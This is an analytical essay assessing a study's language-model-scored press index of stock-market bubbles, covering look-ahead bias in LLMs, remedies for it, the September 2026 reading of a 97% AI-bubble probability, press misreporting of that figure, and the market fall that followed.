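The most likely explanation for the conflict with Greenwood and Stolborg, which a footnote in Lamont's essay points to, is that they studied individual stocks. An article about a company usually covers its products, profits and rivals, which a writer can report accurately without asking whether the share price makes sense. A writer covering the whole market has little to discuss except whether prices make sense. In 1999, newspapers could therefore publish admiring coverage of Yahoo while debating whether technology shares were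 in a bubble.

The samples also differ in how well known their events are. Greenwood and Stolborg's 5,306 episodes, more than 120 a year, include many in companies that hardly anyone remembers and few journalists would have had reason to examine, while a list of 22 bubbles contains mostly events large enough to become famous. The figure of under 10% comes from counting words such as "bubble", which would miss a phrase like "speculative orgy", so the count may have missed some company articles that described a bubble in other words.

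AI shares are a group larger than a single stock but smaller than a whole market, and the dot-com boom is the closest precedent for a bubble in such a group. An index of 400 dot-com stocks rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in the next nine months, according to *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*, from Stanford University Press. The S&P 500 eventually lost only about half its value. Yet the boom prompted much public argument about a bubble, which suggests journalists can recognise one in a group of companies if the group is large enough.

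The researchers could check this with their existing article scores by calculating one AUC for articles about individual companies and another for articles about industries or the whole market. If only the industry and market articles separated bubbles from normal months, many admiring company profiles could pull the index down during a boom, and leaving those profiles out would improve it.

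## Whether the language model was using hindsight

The training data of the language model that scored the articles almost certainly included many accounts of the 2000 crash in internet shares, which a journalist writing about those shares in 1999 could not have foreseen. If that information raises the score of a 1999 article, the index will look better at identifying past bubbles than it could have been at the time. Economists call this look-ahead bias.

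A language model can use knowledge of events before an article's publication without hindsight bias. A reader in 1999 knew about the crash of 1929 and could compare the internet boom with it. Only knowledge of later events causes the bias, and its effect can be indirect. Many readers in 1999 took "new economy" as a plain description of what computers were doing to business. In text written since 2000, the phrase often appears in accounts of a bubble, so a model trained on that text may give a higher score to any article that uses it.

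Even a modest hindsight bias would matter. If the index follows bell curves of equal width in bubble and normal months, its AUC of 74% means that its average is about 0.9 standard deviations higher in bubble months. If hindsight accounted for a third of that gap, the gap without it would be 0.6 and the AUC would be 66%.

### What language models recall about markets

Language models can recall market data in surprising detail. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and interest rate decisions. Models had to choose each number from four options. The paper excluded questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would succeed about 27% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% right, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older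 model from Meta, got 43%.

Recall like this can pass for skill at forecasting. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, but no news. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down" shows how strongly it recalls the day. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% for Kodak on 29 July 2020. Kodak had just announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares more than quadrupled at one point that day.

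Gao and his co-authors then had the same model forecast the next day's returns from news headlines. When its forecast was one step more favourable, the return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened this link by about a third. After December 2023, when the model's training data ended, recall fell almost to zero and the extra strength disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from memory.

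Another approach is to compare models that differ mainly in whether their training data included later text. In *DatedGPT* (2026), later text raised the Sharpe ratio of a simulated trading strategy, which measures return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65 (14%) for one model and from 3.37 to 3.52 (4%) for another. These gains are real but modest. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) also judged the bias modest, because a model limited to text from before each date traded on news about as successfully as the best unrestricted ones.

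These studies mostly concern daily returns, which are written about far less than the crash of 2000. Somoza, Didisheim and Fraschini (2025) found that the bias varied with the size of the model and the granularity of the data, and was negligible for small models and fine-grained data. A monthly index of whole markets is much coarser than a daily record of single shares, so the trading results may understate the risk of hindsight bias in a bubble index.

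On the other hand, the trading studies required forecasts, whereas most of the bubble index's questions are about what an article describes. A model can rate the euphoria in a paragraph without using information about what happened next. Hindsight is more likely to affect the press-implied crash probability, because the training data may contain the correct answer to a question about a crash in the next six months.

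### Hiding the date

One remedy is to remove the details that reveal when an article appeared. Engelberg, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a method called entity neutering, in which a language model repeatedly edits a text to take out identifying information. An invented sentence from 1999 shows how this might go:

"Yahoo's shares have doubled since January, although the internet portal earns almost nothing."

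The first edit replaces "Yahoo" with "a company" and "since January" with "this year". But "internet portal" still points to the late 1990s, so a second edit might replace that phrase with "business". Researchers can ask the model to guess the year after each edit and stop when its guesses are no better than chance.

By then the sentence no longer shows that the company belonged to a fashionable new industry, which is part of the evidence for a bubble. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) makes the same general point, that masking reduces leakage but may damage the meaning. Masking may not even stop the leakage, as Gao and colleagues cite work by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu in which models could still recall past values despite it. Economist articles would be especially hard to disguise, since the subject and prose of an 1845 article about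 railway shares reveal its period.

Numbers are easier to disguise than text. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave three recent models monthly data on American shares from the dot-com boom and the years around the 2008 crisis. Park replaced the dates with numbers, removed the index's name and rescaled the prices to start at 100. The models correctly predicted the direction of the next month's price between 49% and 63% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. With 72 months in each episode, that is close to what guessing could produce, so there is little sign that the models recognised two very famous episodes. But Park did not repeat the test with the dates visible, so the result doesn't show how much difference the disguise made.

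### Telling the model to ignore later events

Instructing a model to answer as if it were 1999 is much cheaper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the outcomes came before the models' training data ended and others came afterwards. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the forecasts would have been about equally accurate for both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

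The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. The two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. A famous crash is probably more like an election in this respect than like a routine business statistic.

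Qian and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to answer as if the date were the end of the month before each fact barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%. However, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. When they set the date to 31 December 2020 and asked for Intel's share price at the end of January, the model chose the correct price, $55.51, and labelled it a prediction. Asking a model whether it already knows an outcome is therefore not a reliable check either.

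*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions have some effect when a question asks directly about a later event, but work poorly when the event is only causally related to the question. This is a serious weakness for a bubble index, because the model has to judge how speculative an article from 1999 is rather than answer whether technology shares crashed in 2000.

A newer method, described in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), changes how the model computes its answer. It searches for a prompt that draws out what the model has memorised, then reduces the influence of that material on the answer. In the most affected of the five models tested, the average correction to simulated trading returns was 67%. The three larger models' returns barely changed in 2025, a year outside the period they might have memorised. This is what should happen if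 the method removes memory without reducing skill, but the test covered only five large companies.

Results about language models can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models and concluded that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026. Most of those effects were mistakes that better models no longer make. Better models are unlikely to remove the hindsight problem, because it comes from the ability to recall past prices, and the stronger models tested by Qian and his co-authors were generally better at that.

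### Using a model that has not read the ending

The safest remedy is to train a model only on text from before the events in question. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model whose developers used only text written before 2000, both for its initial training and for teaching it to follow instructions. It could score articles from January 2000 onwards without any information about the dot-com crash or the 2008 crisis.

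Such models are much weaker than current ones. Qian and colleagues tested several with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and found that they often chose the first answer regardless of the question. When the researchers read off the answers in a different way, the models were right 25% to 30% of the time, about the same as guessing, even for facts from before their training data ended. A model this weak might well miss the irony in an Economist leader. A model whose training data ends in 1999 also wouldn't help with most of the 22 bubbles. To score them all without hindsight, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before the railway mania, and the amount of such text is tiny by current standards.

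Researchers can instead keep a strong model and test it only on events after its training data ended. This works well for daily share prices, because a year has about 250 trading days for each of thousands of companies. Bubbles are too rare for this test. The list has 22 in about 170 years, so collecting ten new ones would take nearly 80 years.

### How Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller avoided the problem

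*Crash Narratives* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2022) measures how often journalists tell the kind of story that follows a crash, and tests whether those stories affect investors. It uses Doc2Vec, an older and simpler method than a general-purpose language model, which turns each article into a list of numbers so that articles with similar language get similar lists. The researchers decided against a general-purpose model because its training data mixes text from all periods.

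They collected *Wall Street Journal* articles from the days after the crashes of 1929 and 1987, then measured how closely each day's news over the next 30 years or so resembled those articles. A report from 2007 scores highly if it reads like one from October 1987, and the comparison articles contain nothing about 2008. As a further check, they built a new version of the model for each year using only earlier *Journal* articles, and they report that their approach limited look-ahead bias.

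The results are consistent with a measure that doesn't use hindsight. A higher number of crash stories predicted greater market volatility, but not the direction of returns. The day after such stories appeared, individual investors gave higher probabilities of a crash, but institutional investors did not.

This method can measure only how closely an article resembles the chosen ones. It can't measure how much speculation an article describes, for example, and a story about a crash would score low if it read nothing like the coverage of 1929 or 1987. The LBS–Cambridge researchers could still use the method to check their index. They could measure how closely later articles resemble Economist articles from the railway mania, then see whether the resemblance rises during the same bubbles as their index.

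### How exposed the bubble index is

Journalists have not reported whether Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis took precautions against hindsight, such as hiding dates or using a date-limited model. Even Wilkins, who describes the method more fully than most, does not raise the subject. News reports usually leave out such details, so the omission is not evidence that the researchers took no precautions. If they trained the model on scored examples, the people who scored them could also have introduced hindsight, because they would have known which booms ended badly.

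The published results rule out the most extreme form of hindsight, in which the model recognised famous bubbles and scored their articles accordingly. Such a model would have an AUC much closer to 100% than the published 74%. It would also have given a crash probability near zero in most months, so the average would have been close to the true rate of 5.7% instead of 20%.

A weaker bias could easily remain. The AUC is 94% for the dot-com boom and averages about 73% for the other bubbles, if each is weighted equally. Hindsight would produce this pattern, because so much of the text available for training discusses that boom, but so would unusually good coverage of it in *The Economist*. The two are hard to separate without results for each bubble.

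Researchers could check for hindsight with a date-only test like the one by Gao and colleagues. They would give the model only a month and the name of the magazine, instead of an article, and ask how speculative the financial coverage was. If the model gave higher scores for bubble months than for normal ones, its scores would reflect knowledge of history. Testing every month would take about 2,040 queries per question, a small addition to the scoring of 468,000 articles. Unless the researchers have done this or something equally strict, 74% is best treated as an upper estimate of how well the index would have worked in real time.

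### Why September 2026 is different

No model's training data can include the end of the AI boom, so the September 2026 reading is free of the hindsight that may affect the historical readings. This makes it harder to compare with them. Researchers may have used scores that contained hindsight to fit a rule that turns index values into probabilities, and they would then be applying it to scores without any.

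In the earlier example, bubble months scored 0.6 standard deviations higher than normal months when the model used only the articles, and 0.9 higher when it also used hindsight. The table covers a case where 13% of months are bubble months. It compares the bubble probability from a rule fitted to the historical scores with the correct probability for a month scored without hindsight.

| Index (standard deviations above the average normal month) | Rule fitted with hindsight | Correct without hindsight |
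|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 29% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% |

Hindsight biases the estimated probability of a bubble in two opposite directions. An article from 2026 gets no boost from a known crash, so it scores lower than an equally heated article from 1999, which lowers the probability. But the rule also gives a high score too much weight, because hindsight accounts for part of the past difference in scores between bubbles and normal months. The second effect is larger when the index is high, so the rule overstates the probability in the months that attract attention.

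Hindsight may also have lowered the scores of past booms that ended quietly. A model trained on later history could treat an excited article about such a boom as harmless, but it can't do this for an article about AI shares. The past would then seem calmer than it did to readers at the time, and the present would look unusually speculative by comparison.

The model may also have absorbed opinions about the AI boom. People were arguing about an AI bubble long before September 2026, and a model trained on those arguments might score an article about AI shares as more speculative than its wording justifies. Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from the subject by replacing the names of AI companies with those of firms in a duller industry and scoring the articles again.

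## The September 2026 reading and the market fall that followed

The dynamic factor model gave a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, and the other two models each gave about 40%. Sputnik reports that all three figures are high by historical standards and that academics have reached no consensus on the 97% estimate.

Sputnik is also the only outlet to report that the same model gave 92% at the peak of the dot-com boom. 中财网 gives no number for 2000, but it writes that the September reading matched or exceeded the reading at that peak, which is consistent with 92%. Even if the 92% and 97% figures are exact, they are weak evidence that the AI boom is more extreme than the dot-com boom. On the steeper of the two illustrative probability curves described earlier, a rise of only 0.37 standard deviations in the index lifts the probability from 92% to 97%.

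The three estimates average 59%, but this gives the models equal weight, and no press account reports separate test results that would show whether they are equally reliable. Having two models at 40% is also not enough reason to dismiss the one at 97%. All three use the same article scores, so they could all be wrong if the language model scored the coverage incorrectly.

### Joining 2026 to an archive that ends in 2013

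The Economist archive in the study ends almost 13 years before the reading. Sputnik reports only that the researchers projected the index to September 2026, and the Chinese verb it uses can mean either "calculate" or "extrapolate". No press account says which text the researchers used for the 153 months from January 2014, or how they joined it to the older series.

The simplest source would be *The Economist*. At the archive's average rate, those months would add about 60,000 articles. The researchers could also have used other publications, or estimated the index from data that had moved with it in the past, such as share prices. It seems unlikely that they used share prices alone, because Grotteria has said that journalists are now warning louder than usual, which would be an odd claim unless someone had scored recent articles.

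A new source could distort the reading if its articles typically score higher or lower than the old ones would have in the same market. For example, suppose the speculation score had an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the old archive, and articles from the new source scored 0.4 points higher only because the source had changed. Every recent month would then look 0.8 standard deviations too speculative, and a month that appeared to be 2.0 standard deviations above normal would really be 1.2 above. Correcting the error would lower the probability from 40% to 25% on one of the two illustrative curves and from 97% to 76% on the other.

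Researchers usually deal with this by scoring both sources for the same few years and subtracting the average difference. The years from 2009 to 2013 would be an obvious choice here. But sentiment was fairly cautious in those five years, so the comparison can't show whether the new source uses more excited language than the old one during a boom, when the difference would matter most. Even a continuous run of Economist articles could need some adjusting, because a digital edition may include short items that never appeared in print.

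It is also unclear how the researchers connected the reading to AI shares. If they used every financial article, the index would also reflect other worries. Oil prices had just spiked in September 2026, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026), and some analysts expected yields above 5% on US government bonds to begin an era of tight money. An article about either subject could raise the score for valuation worries or crash risk without mentioning AI. In that case the 97% would be the probability of a bubble somewhere in the markets, and the link to AI would be the researchers' interpretation. It is a reasonable interpretation, since AI companies dominated the stock market, but the index would not have tested it.

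Alternatively, they could have scored only articles about AI companies. Those scores should then be compared with scores for articles about railways in 1845 or internet companies in 1999, not with financial coverage as a whole, because articles about a fashionable industry probably score higher for speculation than the average financial article even when there is no bubble.

### What a probability of 97% requires

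As in the earlier base-rate example, the odds of a bubble after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in a bubble than outside one. This calculation is called Bayes' rule.

If 10% of months are bubble months, the odds of a bubble before seeing the articles are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. A probability of 97% means odds of 0.97 ÷ 0.03 = 32.3, so reaching it requires a likelihood ratio of 32.3 ÷ 0.111 = 291. Reaching 40% requires a ratio of only 6.

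| Assumed base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 40% | For 92% | For 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 219 | 614 |
| 10% | 6 | 104 | 291 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 46 | 129 |

A medical test that is right for 95% of sick people and 95% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 19. One positive result would raise the probability of illness from 10% to 68%. Reaching 97% would take two positive results from tests with independent errors.

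A probability of 97% allows for few false alarms in the historical record. With a base rate of 10%, the 2,040 months from 1843 to 2013 contain 204 bubble months and 1,836 normal ones. If half of the bubble months had coverage as intense as that of September 2026, only about three normal months in 170 years could have matched it. A probability of 40% would allow 153 such months. The 97% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the record, since one more year of equally intense coverage without a bubble would reduce it to 87%.

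Even if the dynamic factor model reached 97% gradually over many months, the total evidence still has to be 291 times as likely in a bubble as outside one.

### What the figure leaves out

The 97% reading does not indicate when a crash might happen. According to Techkoll, the researchers say that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. The press-implied crash probability covers a six-month period and would be much more useful to someone worried about a collapse, but press accounts give its historical average and not its value for September 2026.

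The figure also does not show how far prices might fall. In the earlier example, a share worth £100 was overpriced at both £130 and £290, so a perfect bubble detector would produce the same result at either price. But a return to £100 would mean a fall of 23% from £130 and 66% from £290.

The researchers regard AI as enormously productive despite the high bubble probability, and think investors are still working out what it is worth, 中财网 reports. They compare it with the internet, which survived even though many of the companies that raised large sums in the 1990s failed. According to Techkoll, they are concerned that the rapid rise in AI shares and the heavy spending on data centres may partly reflect speculative expectations rather than the companies' prospects.

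### From a bubble probability to a crash headline

Most of the misleading reports presented the probability of a bubble as a prediction of a crash. This began before London Business School published its article. Around 19 November, the German headline of *97 Prozent Blasen-Gefahr* (2026) said that a new study warned of an AI stock-market crash.

The headline of LBS's 25 November article went further, suggesting that the bubble was bursting and that readers should expect a "major market collapse". Neither claim follows from the 97% reading, which is for September. Share prices peaked in early October, so the reading can't show that a bubble was bursting in November. The advice to prepare for a crash is easier to defend, because a company can sensibly prepare for an event with only a 20% chance of happening. But "expect" implies that a collapse is likely, and the researchers had warned against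 that conclusion. Grotteria is one of the article's two named authors, so outside journalists aren't entirely to blame for the exaggeration, although authors often don't write their own headlines.

The study's language is milder. Wilkins quotes its statement that current readings "are at levels that historically have been associated with bubbles", but the article, published on 1 December by the technology news site Futurism, has a headline about the bubble bursting at that moment. It mentions that the researchers used three models but gives only the 97% figure. It also presents the 94% ranking score for the dot-com boom as a probability, so a reader would naturally conclude that the index stood at 94% then and 97% now. The mistake does little harm because the correct figure for the dot-com boom is 92%.

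Other outlets then repeated Futurism's version. Вильтовский's Russian article *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху* ("Scientists have calculated how close the AI market has come to collapse") cites Futurism and also leaves out the 40% estimates. It says that a neural network estimated the probability of the bubble, but the language model only scored the articles, and a separate statistical model turned the scores into a probability. In Ukraine, 24 Канал's *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026) claimed in its headline that scientists had proved the bubble's existence, and in its summary that they were also predicting when it would burst.

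Sputnik, Techkoll and The Intellectualist did better, giving the 40% estimates alongside the 97%. An AI system wrote Techkoll's report and a human editor reviewed it. The report drew on the Swedish financial channel EFN, which had drawn on the American broadcaster CNBC. It still described the 94% correctly, so distance from the original study doesn't explain Futurism's mistake.

### The market from October to December

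American share indexes mostly peaked in early October, days after the month covered by the reading ended. In Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026), a blog post of 20 November, the economist Menzie Chinn quotes Fox's suggestion that the long rise in share prices since 2009 may already be over. Chinn adds that prices had fallen a long way relative to the profits analysts expected, especially for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies. But the S&P 500 was still very expensive relative to its average profits over the previous ten years.

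The first measure is less reassuring than it looks, because it relies on expected profits, which investors misjudge in a bubble. In Greenwood and Stolborg's study of single stocks, analysts were most hopeful about stocks that were about to crash. The ten-year average avoids this problem, but it makes any company that has grown quickly look expensive.

Professional investors were already pulling back from technology. In Bank of America's November survey, fund managers with an unusually large share of their money in technology outnumbered those with an unusually small share by 12 percentage points. The gap had been 37 points a month earlier, and the drop was the largest since June 2006, according to Lichtenberg.

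Shares in Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, had fallen about 48% from their peak by late November, 中财网 reports. They would have to rise by 92% to recover. The fall was just short of the 50% that Greenwood and Stolborg required to count a single stock as having crashed.

The main indexes swung sharply from day to day. On 25 November, when LBS published its article, shares recovered most of their steep early losses, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). They rose strongly in the next session, on 27 November, ending what KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) called Wall Street's best week in more than a year. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

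The table's closing levels for 27 November come from Reuters, and those for 4 December come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The levels for the other two days are calculated from the gains and losses in the same reports.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | 7,183 | 23,585 | 50,183 |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 24,130 | 50,781 |
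| 3 December | 7,406 | 24,773 | 51,157 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,187 | 50,761 |

The Nasdaq rose 5% between 25 November and 3 December, then lost about half of that gain in one day. The S&P 500 stood at almost the same level on both Fridays.

The fall on 4 December was concentrated in technology, which lost more than 3.8%, while five of the other ten sectors did not fall, Xinhua reports. Nvidia lost 7.81% and its rival AMD lost 8.02%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Investors had learned that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. US senators had also questioned Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December about the suspected diversion of its chips, and a news report suggested that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing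 its accounts.

### Economists for and against a bubble

Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel Prize in economics, had already concluded that AI shares were in a bubble and that it was bursting. *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026), published on 23 November, relies mainly on the ratio of the total value of American shares to the country's annual economic output. At the end of September, this ratio was well above its level at the peak of the dot-com boom. It covers all shares, but AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 and accounted for most of the ratio's recent rise.

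A high ratio can be justified if investors have good reason to expect higher profits. If companies' profits equal 10% of economic output and investors pay 20 times profits for their shares, the shares are worth 200% of output. If profits rose to 15% of output, the shares would be worth 300% at the same multiple. Faster economic growth could also justify a high ratio, because today's prices would be lower relative to future output. Krugman accepts for the sake of argument that AI could bring both changes, though productivity is growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average.

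Krugman's main question is who will collect the profits from AI. Investors have priced the leading AI companies as though each will dominate its market for decades, as Microsoft did. But those companies face growing competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download and that perform almost as well at a fraction of the cost. If competition keeps prices low, most of the benefit of AI will go to the businesses and people who use it. AI shares could then prove badly overpriced even if AI transforms the economy.

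Krugman admits he is less confident than he was about the American housing bubble 20 years earlier, because AI is so new that past patterns may not apply. Since his argument uses market values rather than newspaper articles, it gives the bubble index some independent support. The argument would be stronger with a record of how often such a high ratio has preceded a long fall in prices.

Owen Lamont went from seeing no bubble yet in American shares to putting the chance of one at 70%. He looks for four signs: overvaluation, widespread belief that prices will keep rising or that there is a bubble, a wave of new share issues, and an inflow of new investors' money. In January, the wave of share issues was missing. Companies usually know their own prospects better than outsiders do, so Lamont takes it as a warning when they sell shares and as a reassurance when they buy them back. By November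 all four signs were more or less present.

The evidence on share issues is weaker than it first appears. By Lamont's count in Lichtenberg, American companies issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the year to 12 November, compared with net buybacks of $69 billion a year earlier. But $2.2 trillion of this is the full market value of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. Without SpaceX, the total is $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, which implies that the remaining companies still bought back a net total of about $84 billion.

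Lamont acknowledges that one company is not enough to make a wave, but thinks a stock market dominated by a few giants may produce waves involving only a few companies. Lamont also isn't sure whether companies are selling shares because they think the price is too high or because they need money for data centres. The second motive would make the signal much weaker, because a company that needs the money would issue shares even at a fair price. Lamont calls the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued".

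Going from a base rate of 10% to a probability of 70% implies a likelihood ratio of 21, between the 6 and the 291 that the study's models would need. Lamont's estimate is a personal judgement, but it draws mostly on different evidence. Only the sign about beliefs overlaps much with what an index of newspaper articles measures.

Other researchers doubted that there was a general bubble. Martin Wells and Abir Sarkar of Cornell University developed a statistical method to distinguish brief volatility from sustained bubble-like behaviour. *Cornell study finds bubble signs in some AI stocks* (2026) reports that they found signs of a bubble in some companies but not in the AI sector as a whole. The article appeared in late August, a month before the period the index reading covers and several weeks before prices peaked, so a final surge could have changed the result.

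Wells and Sarkar's conclusion conflicts with only one of the LBS–Cambridge study's three models, the one that put the probability of a bubble at 97%. The other two put it at 40%, which also makes a bubble less likely than not.

### How far the fall tests the index

A market fall soon after a high reading does not by itself show that the index was right, because prices can fall for other reasons. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research which concluded in August that AI shares could suffer a severe correction whether their prices were speculative or rational.

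This can happen when interest rates rise. Lamont says that long-term rates after inflation rose by about one percentage point during 2026. In the earlier example, a share whose payments grow by 3% a year was worth £250 to investors who wanted a 5% return. If they require 6% instead, it is worth £5 ÷ (0.06 − 0.03) = £167, so its price should fall by a third even though nobody overpaid at the start. Shares in companies that expect most of their profits far in the future are especially sensitive to changes in the required return.

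On 4 December technology shares dropped sharply even though the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, which should have helped them. The news about OpenAI's revenue explains that day better than interest rates do. The fall can't settle whether Fama or Krugman is right. Fama could argue that the news was new information, which investors could not have included in September's prices. Krugman could reply that those prices made sense only if nothing of the kind ever happened.

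Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the fall should raise someone's estimate of the chance of a bubble. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fall like this one has a 15% chance of coming within about two months in a bubble and a 5% chance otherwise. The fall is then three times as likely in a bubble, so it would be real evidence of one, but far from proof. Someone who started at 40% should move to 67%, and someone who started at 97% should move to 99%.

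The fall is much weaker evidence about which of the models to trust. Under the same assumptions, a model that gave a 97% probability of a bubble would have implied a 14.7% chance of the fall, and one that gave 40% would have implied a 9% chance. The fall was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the first model.

Even a firm verdict that AI shares were in a bubble would favour the 97% estimate over the 40% one by only 0.97 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. A verdict that there was no bubble would favour the 40% estimate much more strongly, by 0.60 ÷ 0.03, or 20 to 1, because the 40% estimate implies a 60% chance of no bubble and the 97% estimate implies only a 3% chance.

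The timing of publication weakens the test further. The study was circulating by 18 November, more than a month after the peak. The September articles were fixed, but the researchers could still have adjusted the models or chosen which result to emphasise after seeing prices fall. There is no evidence that they did. A copy of the September reading dated before the peak would remove the doubt.

Many others also gave warnings in September. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* covered analysts who thought the AI boom was ending. Ma (2026), in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*, reported a forecast that shares would fall by 21% in 2027. An index of press coverage will rise when such views are common in the financial press, so its high reading partly repeats them. But the index can also show how unusual that level of worry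 is compared with the past 170 years, which no single analyst can judge from memory.

The forecast in Ma's article is also much easier to check than the bubble probability, because it names a year and a size. The closest the index comes to such a forecast is its historical link with the Nasdaq, in which high readings came before lower returns over the following 12 to 24 months. For the September 2026 reading, that period ends between September 2027 and September 2028, and early December prices cover only about the first two months of it.
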